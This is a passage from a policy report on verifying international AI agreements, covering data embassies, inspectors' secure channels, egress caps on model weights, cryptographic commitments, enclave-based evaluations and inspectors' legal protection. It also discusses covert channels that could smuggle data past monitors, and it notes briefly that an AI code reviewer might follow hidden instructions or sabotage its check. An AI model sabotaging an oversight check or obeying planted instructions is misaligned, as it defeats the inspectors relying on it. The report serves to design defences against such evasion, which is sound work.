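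Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law combines the two approaches. The regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST (2025)), opened a public consultation on it in April 2025. The draft provides for three kinds of hub, each of which can be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) compares them:

| Hub | Operator | Law that applies | Privileges |
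|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | Similar to diplomatic ones |
| Extended | A company with that government's backing | The same government's | Possibly similar, but the wording is unclear |
| Virtual | A Saudi-incorporated service provider | That of the customer's home State | None |

The privileges of a private hub would cover "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Unlike the privileges in the Luxembourg agreements, they would therefore extend to people, although a treaty with each guest State would have to settle the details.

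The Saudi government would keep more control than Luxembourg did. Its authorities could intervene at a private hub in an emergency, according to Al Tamimi & Company (2025). They could also act against a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that its content might harm Saudi Arabia or another State. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or because diplomatic relations had ended. Consular law, by contrast, continues to protect the archives after relations break down. The law firms' summaries differ on how long a hub's protections would last after termination. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* gives 120 days for virtual hubs and, for the other two types, whatever period the treaty with the guest State sets.

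The draft does not appear to have become law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not yet in force, and no one seems to have reported its enactment as of early December 2026.

These later schemes are aimed at more than governments that need a backup. The Saudi regulator wants extended and virtual hubs to attract major AI and cloud companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* proposes going beyond stored records and, in some cases, giving States access to computing power and AI infrastructure abroad.

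### Legal control and physical control

Nighat (2026) argues in *Data embassies* that the model depends on the treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of private companies, and that it fails if any of these does. Even the Estonian project relied on Microsoft for technical help and on Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia for its cloud infrastructure. Nighat also doubts that many other States could copy the project, because Estonia had decades of experience with digital government and European Union law protected both parties.

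The legal scholar Rachovitsa takes a more favourable view. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she argues that a State can exercise effective control over its data outside its own territory by combining new technology with specially written international law. She also finds some legal problems in putting the model into practice.

Encryption can keep a data embassy's files secret, but it doesn't guarantee access to them. If Estonia encrypts the files it stores in Luxembourg and keeps the keys at home, Luxembourg can't read them even if its police enter the server room. But Luxembourg supplies the building, the electricity and the outside connections, and it could shut off the power and connections in minutes. Estonia could take the dispute to arbitration, but that would not bring the servers back online.

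A backup copy makes this weakness easier to accept. If each site has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.01%. But two data centres in the same war may well fail together, which is a good argument for Monaco's 150 kilometres and perhaps for a much greater distance.

Suppliers can also be subject to the laws of a third State. The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, and Luxembourg's promises to Estonia don't bind an American court. In November 2026 the State Department instructed its diplomats to defend the law against foreign objections, according to a Reuters report carried by EconoTimes (2026). A State can probably protect its data better by owning the servers and keeping the encryption keys than through any clause in its agreement with the host.

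In March 2026, drones struck Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf. Nighat reports that airports came to a standstill, the stock market shut and businesses stalled. Inviolability would not have stopped the drones. Rachovitsa discusses the duties of third States under diplomatic law and the law of armed conflict, and those duties might support a later claim for compensation. The strikes strengthen the case for keeping a copy of a State's data abroad but weaken the case for keeping it in the Gulf, where Bahrain and Saudi Arabia both hope to host data embassies.

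These agreements have also hardly been tested under pressure. Only a few nations have formal data embassies, according to a forecast by the research firm Gartner reported in *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk* (Davison, 2026). Estonia and Monaco both chose Luxembourg, a friendly host that wants to promote itself as a trustworthy place for data and would lose a lot by breaking its word. No dispute under either agreement seems to have become public. The weaknesses of the consular rules are much better known because those rules have been tested in Tehran and Istanbul.

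### An inspectorate's own servers

The Estonian agreement would suit an inspectorate that wanted to keep its own servers at or near a developer's site. The servers could hold the inspectorate's tests, notes, logs and the fingerprints of inspected models, encrypted with keys that the developer never has. The agreement would be less suitable for a computer that runs the developer's model, because both sides would have to trust that computer.

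The agreement would need the developer as a third party. Luxembourg controls the police and holds a majority stake in the company that owns Monaco's premises, so it can promise nearly everything Monaco needs. At an AI site, the host State and the developer would have to share those promises. Monaco's closed list of people who may enter is better than Estonia's ban on officials, because it would also keep out the developer's engineers. The requirement to notify Monaco of a sale would also be useful, since a developer may rent its data centre from a company that could sell it.

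If the inspectors rented space in a separate data centre nearby, the developer would have less power over their servers. It could no longer cut off the electricity or easily hide a microphone in the room. But the inspectors would have to get their records safely from the developer's site to the servers, and deal with a second landlord.

Article 6 would be dangerous if the inspectorate adopted it unchanged. Estonia stores its own data, so treating everything in the room as Estonian archives does little harm. But if an inspector secretly copied a developer's weights onto the inspectorate's server, the same wording would protect the stolen copy. The agreement should provide that a developer's weights and code never become the inspectorate's archives, wherever they are. Any arrangement for a joint search of the inspectors' office should also cover the server.

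The two sides could also limit the servers' storage, much as Estonia and Luxembourg agree on equipment. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes if each parameter uses 2 bytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce that to about 0.5 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A server with 0.3 terabytes of storage couldn't hold even the compressed copy, but would have room for many notes. Someone could still move the weights out in pieces, and detailed logs might need more space, so the limit would help only alongside other checks.

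A long notice period would stop a developer from evicting the servers just as the inspectors found something. Twenty-four months is probably more than a developer would accept, but the period should at least outlast any inspection already under way. The inspectorate should also keep an encrypted second copy of its records in another State, in case someone seizes the first, as Iraqi soldiers seized UNSCOM's papers in Baghdad.

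### A developer's weights in an inviolable room

The same protections could keep inspectors away from the weights they need to check. Suppose a State runs an AI project and stores a copy of its model abroad on Estonia's terms. The host could not let inspectors into the room, even if it had promised in another treaty to open every data centre on its territory. If inspectors got in anyway, the equipment would be immune from a court order and the model would be protected as part of the owner's archives. The ban on misuse might not help either, because the room is meant for storing data.

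Monaco's version would be worse for inspectors because its ban also covers officials of foreign bodies, so an international inspectorate could not argue that the drafters meant to keep out only local police.

A private developer can't normally make a treaty, but Saudi Arabia's extended hubs might give it similar protection through its home government. Computer Weekly reports that the draft would offer embassy status to foreign computer systems, and that some analysts expected this to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted AI chips. If those analysts are right, large AI systems could be housed in hubs that neither Saudi officials nor outside inspectors had a general right to enter.

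An agreement on AI inspection should therefore guarantee inspectors access before anyone moves weights into such a room. The State that owns the data would have to consent in advance to the inspectors' entry, and the host would have to let them reach the premises. The consent should cover the premises, the equipment and the relevant files, because a waiver for the room alone would not give access to the files. The owner should not be able to withdraw its consent during an inspection. The agreement need not let the host's police enter, so the owner could keep the protection it wanted from its host.

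The inspectors would rarely need to see everything. Estonia's population register, for example, has nothing to do with AI. The owner could put declared weights on separate racks and keep the other racks closed. Inspectors could then check the weights' fingerprint and the access logs with the owner's representative present.

Outside checks of this kind have some support. In May 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain published a framework for digital embassies. According to ComplexDiscovery, the framework recommends independent audits, AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the work, and a log of all access requests that an independent body can review. These recommendations are not binding, but Saudi Arabia could write similar requirements into its law or its first data embassy treaties. Changing an existing agreement would be harder. Estonia's, for example,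 can be amended only if both States agree.

Bahrain's approach may be easier to combine with inspection, since it already lets the home State order access to stored content. A home State that had joined an AI agreement could use this power to open its developer's files to inspectors. But a home State could also refuse in order to hide the files, and its exclusive jurisdiction would make it hard for anyone else to order access.

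The power to close a hub would be a poor substitute for access. If Saudi Arabia ended an arrangement because it suspected a dangerous model, the operator of a virtual hub would have 120 days to move the model elsewhere, and the inspectors might never learn what had been there.

Even with reserved access, a State could hide an undeclared copy among the closed racks, because a few terabytes take up little space. But a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running a leading model for many users takes a lot of chips and electricity. The host supplies the electricity and, under an agreement like Estonia's, must also approve the equipment. It could therefore tell inspectors, without opening the door, whether a room that supposedly held only a backup had started to use power like a working AI system.

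## Secure channels and what an inspector may take away from a developer's site

Inspectors with a locked office and their own servers still have to send reports from the developer's site to headquarters. In consular law, the first two paragraphs of Article 35 require the host State to "permit and protect" a consulate's communication for all official purposes. The consulate may write in code to its own government and to that government's embassies and other consulates anywhere in the world. Its official correspondence is inviolable, and this covers all correspondence relating to the post and its functions.

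Of the means of communication it covers, Article 35 requires the host's consent only for radio transmitters, and it gives no reason. Presumably hosts minded a coded telegram less because it passed through their own network, where they could at least see its length and destination.

### What an unreadable message could contain

A host State can tolerate messages it can't read from a consul because the consul has no special access to the State's secrets. An inspector at an AI developer does have special access to the developer's secrets, so if the inspector sends an encrypted message, the developer can't tell whether it contains findings or part of the model.

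The developer can see how long the message is, though, and this helps because models are very large and reports are small. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to send at two speeds, the slower of which is roughly that of a modem from the early 1980s. The size of the training code is invented.

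| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 254 years |
| Same model squeezed to one bit per parameter | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 32 years |
| Training code | 50 megabytes | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| Inspectors' report | 10 kilobytes | Under a tenth of a second | 80 seconds |
| One page of text | 3 kilobytes | Under a tenth of a second | 24 seconds |

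At the slower speed, inspectors could send a report in a few minutes, but stealing the model would take more than a lifetime. Compressing the model to one bit per parameter would shorten that to 32 years but would probably damage it. The slower speed protects the training code less well, so the line also needs a daily limit. At 50 kilobytes a day, sending the code in the table would take 1,000 days.

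But the same terabyte fits on one drive in a sealed bag, and a courier could have it in another country by evening. A slow line gives no protection if the inspector may also carry out a bag that nobody can open. An AI agreement therefore can't copy all of Article 35. Inspectors would keep the right to bring in sealed equipment, but they should send encrypted messages only by the slow line and take out a drive only after the developer has checked what is on it.

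Security specialists call a cap of this kind egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever the method of attack. Text also compresses much better than weights, so a strict cap need not stop useful text from getting out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that the company already uses a preliminary version to protect its own weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) puts the limit in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. It also requires the model to be much larger than whatever legitimately has to leave. An inspectors' line easily meets that condition, though a developer's connection to millions of customers may not.

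The developer should consent to the line before the inspection, just as a host State must consent before a consulate installs a transmitter, and should not be able to withdraw that consent during a visit. The agreement should also specify whom inspectors may contact over the line. Article 35 protects coded messages to the sending State's own offices, and inspectors likewise need to reach only their headquarters and perhaps another team.

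### Secrets that fit on a page

A cap protects weights because they are large, but some of a developer's most valuable secrets are tiny. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) likewise describes algorithmic secrets as "often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure". A training method that fits on a page would take 24 seconds to send over the slower line. Lowering the cap further doesn't help, because the inspectors' findings are about the same size as these secrets and would be slowed just as much.

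The secret may be even smaller. Scher notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A rival with ten promising ideas would pay a lot to know which one worked for a leading developer, because it could skip most of the expensive experiments. Naming one idea out of ten takes less than four bits, and a computer normally uses eight to store a single letter, so any line that can carry a report can also carry this secret.

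An inspector could also remember the method and tell someone about it, so the remedies have to apply to people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would bind verification staff to confidentiality and make leaks a crime. The threat of prison deters some people, but it can't undo a leak. Managed access inside the site protects the developer better by limiting how many inspectors read its training code and how much of it they read.

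### Sending out only results

The simplest way to reduce the information that leaves the site is to do the analysis there. Scher describes an AI system that would read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what bears on compliance. For example, it might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without showing the algorithm to anyone, including the inspectors.

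One difficulty, according to Scher, is that the inspectors would have to be sure the reviewing system had read all the relevant code every time. It might also review the code badly, follow instructions hidden in it, or try to sabotage the check. Headquarters would receive only a conclusion, with little evidence to support it if the developer disputed it.

Human auditors can follow up an odd result, and Scher cites a precedent for keeping them on site permanently: the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But auditors learn from what they read, and could leak a developer's methods. Scher suggests that automated checks could do the routine work and pass a case to a person only when something looks wrong. This seems a sensible compromise, since people would still investigate odd results but fewer of them could leak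 a method.

Fixed report formats limit how much information the results can carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats, along with rate limits and quotas, for everything that leaves a data centre. A form with 40 yes-or-no questions can carry at most 40 bits, and somebody may detect a false answer by comparing it with the evidence. One page of free text can carry 24,000 bits. An inspector could hide a 40-bit message on that page by choosing between two synonyms in 40 places, and the text would still read normally. But inspectors can't describe an unexpected discovery by ticking boxes, so they could send the form every day and use free text only when they find something the form can't express.

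Even then some leakage would remain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers how a developer might hide data in a data centre's ordinary traffic, and concludes that blocking every bit is "likely futile". In its worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity could secretly send about 40 megabits a second through small unpredictable variations in the model's answers, enough to move 1 terabyte in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day, but that is still enough to send a page of text in about three weeks.

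Cankaya and colleagues worry that a developer could hide the results of undeclared work from its inspectors, and their worst case assumes that the developer controls every answer the model gives. Still, the hidden channel in that case is 40,000 times faster than the inspectors' line, which runs at 1 kilobit a second. A developer worried about its weights leaking should probably check its customer traffic before it objects to the inspectors' reports.

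### What the developer may read

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats raw data differently from inspectors' own papers, which suggests a fair rule for AI inspections. The developer could review raw material, such as logs, settings and test outputs, but not the inspectors' findings. It could also confirm that a drive holds the listed files and no model weights. It should have a short deadline for these checks, and it should not be able to remove a record merely because the record is embarrassing.

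The developer will learn something about what the inspectors are looking for from which records they copy. The inspectors can reveal less by asking for more than they need, for example a whole year's log when they are only interested in March.

The rule is also hard to apply when a finding has to describe the developer's technology. An inspector can hardly explain why some code breaks a rule without explaining what the code does. Such explanations should go in a technical annex that the developer may review, and the findings should refer to the annex by paragraph number. A dishonest inspector could ignore this and put these details in the encrypted findings, and nobody on site would notice.

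Delayed reading would make that riskier for the inspector. The developer would keep a copy of every outgoing encrypted message. After an agreed time, perhaps 60 days after the final report, the inspectorate would hand over the key so the developer could read the messages. By then it would be too late to stop a leak, but the developer would know which message contained it. The inspectorate should commit to the key when it sends the message, because with some ciphers a cheat can prepare two keys that decrypt the same message into two different texts.

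*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) reports a test in which a system for a private AI service declared and signed the text of an investigation report before sending it to the service's provider. The user and the provider then retrieved identical text. Inspectors would need a delay before the developer could read their findings, because a developer that read them at once would learn everything the encryption was supposed to keep from it.

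The developer should never learn the names of whistleblowers, even after 60 days. Inspectors could send the names in a separate encrypted message, and the inspectorate would keep the key. The developer could not read this message in the later check, so it should be very short. A limit of 200 bytes would leave room for several names, but also for a sentence or two about a training method.

### Duplicate copies and commitments

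Once raw material has left the site, either side might change it or accuse the other of doing so. Chemical inspectors deal with this by dividing samples, and copying a log is easier. The inspectors and the developer could put the same files on two drives, put both sides' seals on each, and take one drive each. If someone seized the inspectorate's drive, the developer would still have a copy. If the two drives differed, the seals might show which one had been opened.

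Like divided samples, this method is unsuitable for weights. It also protects the evidence only from later changes. If the developer doctored the log before anyone copied it, both drives would hold the same false log under intact seals.

A cryptographic commitment does much of the same work in a few dozen bytes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, describe it as a short string that commits someone to a piece of data without revealing it. The person who holds a document *m* picks a long random number *r* and computes

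*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. They give *c* to the other side and keep *r* and *m*. Later they reveal both, and the other side repeats the calculation to see whether the result is the same. The random number matters when the document is short. If *m* could only be "pass" or "fail", the other side could work out the fingerprint of each word and see which one matched, but it can't do this without knowing *r*.

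A typical commitment is 256 bits long and takes about a quarter of a second to send on the slower line. A developer could therefore commit to its logs every day and send the commitments to headquarters while keeping the logs on site. If an inspector asked for the March log in June, the developer could not substitute an altered one. Scher suggests a signed ledger of software code on the same principle.

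The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would commit a developer to a record of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. Devices on the cables compute hashes of the traffic and send only those hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the developer an identical copy of the signal, so the developer can check that only hashes are leaving. Another device releases the hashes on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a message.

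This is nearly the opposite of a consul's coded telegram. The developer can see everything the verifier receives, but the verifier learns almost nothing until it picks a hash and asks for the matching data to be checked.

The verifier can check a sample of the records, just as inspectors can examine a sample of the racks in a hall. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance of catching a developer that falsified one record in a thousand, regardless of the total number of records.

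Commitments can't prove that a record was true in the first place, and they can't recover data that the developer claims to have lost. An agreement should therefore treat a missing record as seriously as an altered one. Developers would also have to start making commitments well before the first inspectors arrived, since a commitment made today can't show whether somebody changed the log yesterday.

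### Tests that stay secret while they run

Hardware-protected computation could keep the inspectors' questions secret while a test runs, when a seal no longer helps. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the software the enclave is running.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used a secure enclave to evaluate a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In their procedure, one party starts the enclave, and both check that the chip's signed statement matches the software they expect. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, each over an encrypted connection. The program runs only after both have approved the code, and they choose in advance who receives the result.

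The questions came from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied the questions for a second test. Neither test required Google to hand over its weights or see the questions. This was real progress from an earlier trial in 2024, which had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of data.

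The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the company's code, because some of it was proprietary. Google's own services signed and verified the statement about the software. According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's secrecy depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not colluding against the user. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model under test. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software. None of this matters much in a friendly trial, but a government that suspected another government of cheating would surely want more assurance.

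The pilot also ran on a single Nvidia chip, whereas leading models need many. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as a next step, and they found legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than the extra computing required. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that researchers repeatedly broke the protection in SGX, an earlier Intel enclave. Ansari proposes a more modest standard, which inspectors already accept when they seal a door, that tampering should leave evidence but need not be impossible.

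Inspectors also can't tell from the enclave alone whether the developer has loaded the right model. They would have to compare the fingerprint of the weights in the enclave with the one recorded for the model the developer trained or uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes much the same point about tests that one country runs on another's models.

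### A jointly checked computer, with the developer as sender

If neither side trusts the other's computers, they can jointly build, maintain and guard a data centre in which no party can read the data. Harack and colleagues call this a neutral mutually verified data centre. Hardware at the developer's site first produces commitments to the model, code and data it uses. The developer later sends the encrypted originals to the neutral centre, which checks them against the commitments. The inspectors' secret tests then run there, and only the results leave the centre.

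This reverses the consular roles. The developer now sends a sealed package to a place it doesn't control, so it needs the protection that a sending State has. Nobody should be able to open or delay the package on the way. The open-or-return rule fits quite well. If the two sides can't agree on the conditions for loading the model, the package goes back unopened and the developer has lost no secrets. But the developer has also avoided the test, so the inspectorate should record a missed inspection.

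The inspectors benefit too, because they no longer have to run their tests on the developer's machine. The only sensitive information they need to take out of the building is what they remember.

The main weakness is the computer itself. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The parties could jointly make simpler devices in older factories, but these could only monitor cables, not run a leading model at a useful speed. Cankaya and colleagues instead suggest using ordinary AI chips without trusting them, and controlling every cable that leaves the room. A chip with a hidden flaw would then be much less able to send anything out.

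Putting several rivals' models in one building would also make it an extremely attractive target. The centre should hold one model at a time and destroy the storage afterwards while the developer watches. Baker and colleagues envision small clusters, which are easier to guard and check.

### How ready these methods are

The verification studies judge the human methods ready and most of the hardware unready.

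| Method | State of readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting the site | Usable now | Ansari |
| Automated code review | Similar tools exist, but outsiders can't easily confirm that every review happened | Scher |
| Cap on outgoing data | In preliminary use | Anthropic |
| Hashing all traffic at a gateway | A design and a small simulation, with no hardware test | Cankaya and colleagues |
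| Hardware-protected tests | Piloted on one chip | Trask and colleagues |
| Hardware protection strong enough for a treaty | Needs more research | Ansari |
| Jointly checked computer | "A tall order" | Scher and Thiergart |

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about the whole system. They judge that States could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think monitoring devices placed outside the AI chips might take as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research. Ansari finds that the hardware a treaty would need most is also the least mature.

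These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because building one device is quicker than convincing two hostile governments that it is safe. The optimistic ones also assume money and political will. A year and a half after the Oxford report, the public evidence is still fairly thin. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. However, they cite other equipment that already works at such speeds.

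Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. An inspectorate that started next year could use visiting inspectors, sealed duplicate drives, commitments and a slow line, none of which needs a new kind of chip.

### One evidence package, from the log to headquarters

In a hypothetical case, inspectors at a developer's site suspect that somebody copied a model's weights to an undeclared cluster in March. They ask for the whole year's access log, and an engineer exports it as a 480-megabyte file while an inspector watches.

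Both sides compute the log's fingerprint for each month and compare the results with the commitments that the developer sent to headquarters during the year. The fingerprints match, so nobody has altered the log since the developer sent those commitments. The developer checks that the file contains only the log. The two sides then copy it onto two drives, seal both, and enter one on the signed list of what will leave the site. Sending the log over the slow line would take 44 days, so a courier will carry it.

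In their own office, the inspectors find that a program copied parts of the weights to undeclared machines on nine nights in March. They write a 10-kilobyte report, encrypt it and send it to headquarters, which receives it 80 seconds later. The developer has a copy of the encrypted message but can't read it yet.

The inspectors also write a five-paragraph technical annex explaining why the copying looks like training and not a backup. The developer has until noon the next day to review it, and objects to the fourth paragraph, which describes how the company divides a training run among its chips. The company considers this one of its best secrets. The inspectors offer to write only that the pattern of copying fits training. The developer agrees, but the inspectors' specialist thinks headquarters will need the details to check the conclusion.

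The inspectors send out the other four paragraphs and the agreed sentence at once, because a dispute over one paragraph should not hold up the rest. They print two copies of the original paragraph, and each side keeps one in an envelope sealed by both. They also send headquarters a commitment to the exact text. This prevents the developer from later claiming that the paragraph was harmless, and the inspectors from claiming that it contained something more damaging.

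A reviewer whom both sides accepted before the visit reads the paragraph on site within two days and decides whether headquarters can judge the finding without the disputed details. Here the reviewer decides that headquarters needs the timing of the copies but not the method of dividing the work. Two sentences go to headquarters and the other three stay in the envelopes. The final report records that the developer withheld three sentences, and why. The developer has no similar right to object to the finding that it used undeclared machines, because the inspectors came to find out whether it had.

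The courier's drive is encrypted in case it is stolen, and the key is sent separately over the slow line. At headquarters, an analyst checks the seals, recomputes the fingerprint and repeats the search for the nine nights. Sixty days after the final report, the developer receives the key to the findings and checks whether the inspectors included its training method.

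## Who could give AI inspectors legal protection

An inspectorate and a developer can agree on a locked office, sealed drives and a slow line, but outsiders may still want what the inspectors have written. Suppose a publisher sues the developer over its training data and learns that inspectors spent a month reading the developer's logs. The publisher's lawyers could serve the inspectorate with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. The publisher never signed the inspection agreement, so it has no reason to respect it.

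A developer can't make the inspectors' notes inviolable, because inviolability restricts what public authorities can do, and a company can't impose that restriction. It can promise by contract to keep its guards out of the inspectors' office, not to sue the inspectors for reading its code, and to warn them if it hears of a warrant. If it breaks a promise, the inspectorate can claim damages. But the contract doesn't bind the police, customs officers or a court that orders an inspector to testify. METR's review at OpenAI had the same limits.

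### Contract, statute, organisation and treaty

Only States can give inspectors legal protection strong enough to stop the police. A country's statute can bind its own police, courts and litigants, but foreign officials can ignore it. In the United States, a state law does not keep federal agents out either.

Governments can also give an inspectorate the status of an international organisation, as they did for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The protection then belongs to the body itself, so nobody has to renegotiate it before each visit. A nonprofit can't acquire this status by calling itself international, and it applies only in States that have accepted it.

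A treaty between States can oblige the host to admit inspectors and protect them, and it gives other governments a right to complain if the host does not. Treaties normally bind States, not companies, so the host may also need a statute that requires developers to admit the inspectors.

| Source | Whom it can restrain | Main gap | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer and its staff | Police, courts, customs, other litigants | The developer, once the term is over |
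| Domestic statute | The developer, and that country's authorities and litigants | Foreign authorities | The legislature |
| Status of an international organisation | Authorities and courts of States that accept it | Gives no right of entry by itself | The member States |
| Treaty between States | The governments that join | Companies, until a statute binds them | A State that withdraws |

Chemical weapons inspectors working in the United States have the last three of these, while AI inspectors so far have contracts and a few new statutes.

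### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The European Union's AI Act probably goes furthest of the laws now in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate risks to the Union as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts, request access to the model, including source code, and fine a developer that fails to provide access. The power to evaluate models began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 left it in place.

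The European Commission adopted the detailed rules on 20 July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the evaluation's confidentiality requires. This would help keep test questions secret, but the logs might be the developer's only way of noticing that an evaluator had copied the weights. The regulation relies instead on the experts' own security arrangements, which the Commission must assess before it appoints the experts. It would be safer to let the developer keep recording how much data leaves its systems, but not the test questions.

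The Commission's rules on choosing experts are better than those in OpenAI's pilot with Transluce, where OpenAI approves each member of the team. The Commission reviews an expert's ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. A developer may send reasoned objections, but only the Commission can dismiss the expert. This resembles the rule that the 1963 consular conference rejected, under which a host country needed serious grounds to remove a consul.

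If the Commission proposes a fine, the developer receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts acting for the developer may see much more, but not the Commission's internal documents. Chemical inspectors similarly separate raw data from their own papers.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* sets out the matching duty of secrecy. Everyone who helps apply the Act must protect trade secrets and source code, subject to exceptions in the Union's trade secrets directive for cases such as whistleblowing.

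These rules protect the developer from the evaluator more than they protect the evaluator. A protocol to the Union's treaties makes the Union's archives inviolable, which should cover the Commission's files. An outside expert's laptop is less clearly covered. Neither Article 92 nor the July regulation makes the expert's notes inviolable, provides a protected office or bars lawsuits against the expert.

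### Outside review in the United States

No federal law appears to require outside review of frontier developers. In July, the governor of Illinois complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a law like his (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). California's governor was still calling for national rules in September (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

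Earlier laws in California and New York generally had developers assess and report their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois added an outside check in 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, starting in January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, and each later one at most $3 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

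Illinois requires AI developers to hire an auditor, and in September California passed two laws regulating who may work as one. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

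None of these laws appears to protect an auditor's notes from a search or a subpoena. The Illinois law may even leave auditors with more records to hand over. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on keeping and publishing audit results, and a litigant can demand any records the law requires someone to keep. A state could make auditors' papers privileged in its own courts, as states do for some other professional records, but the state could not bind a customs officer at an airport.

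### When a chemical inspector needs a warrant

Chemical inspectors get their privileges from a treaty, but the US Constitution protects private factory owners against searches. Congress passed a law in 1998 to reconcile the two. According to Counsel Stack's *Authority to conduct inspections*, the National Authority, which is the State Department, must authorise every inspection.

*Title 22* of the U.S. Code then requires the government to ask the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". What happens after a refusal depends on the kind of inspection.

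For a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of wrongdoing. A judge must promptly issue the warrant if a sworn statement shows, among other things, that the site has to report under the convention, that the inspectorate selected it by the proper procedure, and that the visit stays within the yearly limits. Most plants face no more than one routine inspection a year.

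A challenge inspection begins with another State's suspicion. If the owner refuses the inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant, supported by sworn evidence giving probable cause to believe someone has broken the law. Once the law authorises an inspection, anyone who wilfully blocks or delays it commits an offence.

The administrative warrant would suit scheduled visits to a declared AI site, since the government could show fairly easily that the developer was on the list. A warrant would be harder to get for suspected cheating, because the evidence might come from a foreign intelligence service that won't show it to an American judge. The developer could also delete its logs while the lawyers prepared the application. It helps that the owner normally has no part in the warrant hearing, but the government has to ask the owner for consent before then, which gives warning.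 An AI statute should require the developer to preserve its records from the time of that request.

Other parts of the law limit what inspectors can do once they are inside:

- An FBI agent accompanies nearly every team, according to the U.S. Code, but environmental and workplace-safety officials may not. This presumably reassures owners that a weapons inspection won't turn into a hunt for other violations. AI developers might want the same assurance about copyright or competition officials.
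- Inspectors may not examine research data unless the convention requires it. That is reasonable for a chemical plant, but an AI inspection would have little left to examine.
- No laboratory outside the United States may analyse the samples. A similar rule for AI evidence would stop the courier with the sealed drive at the border.
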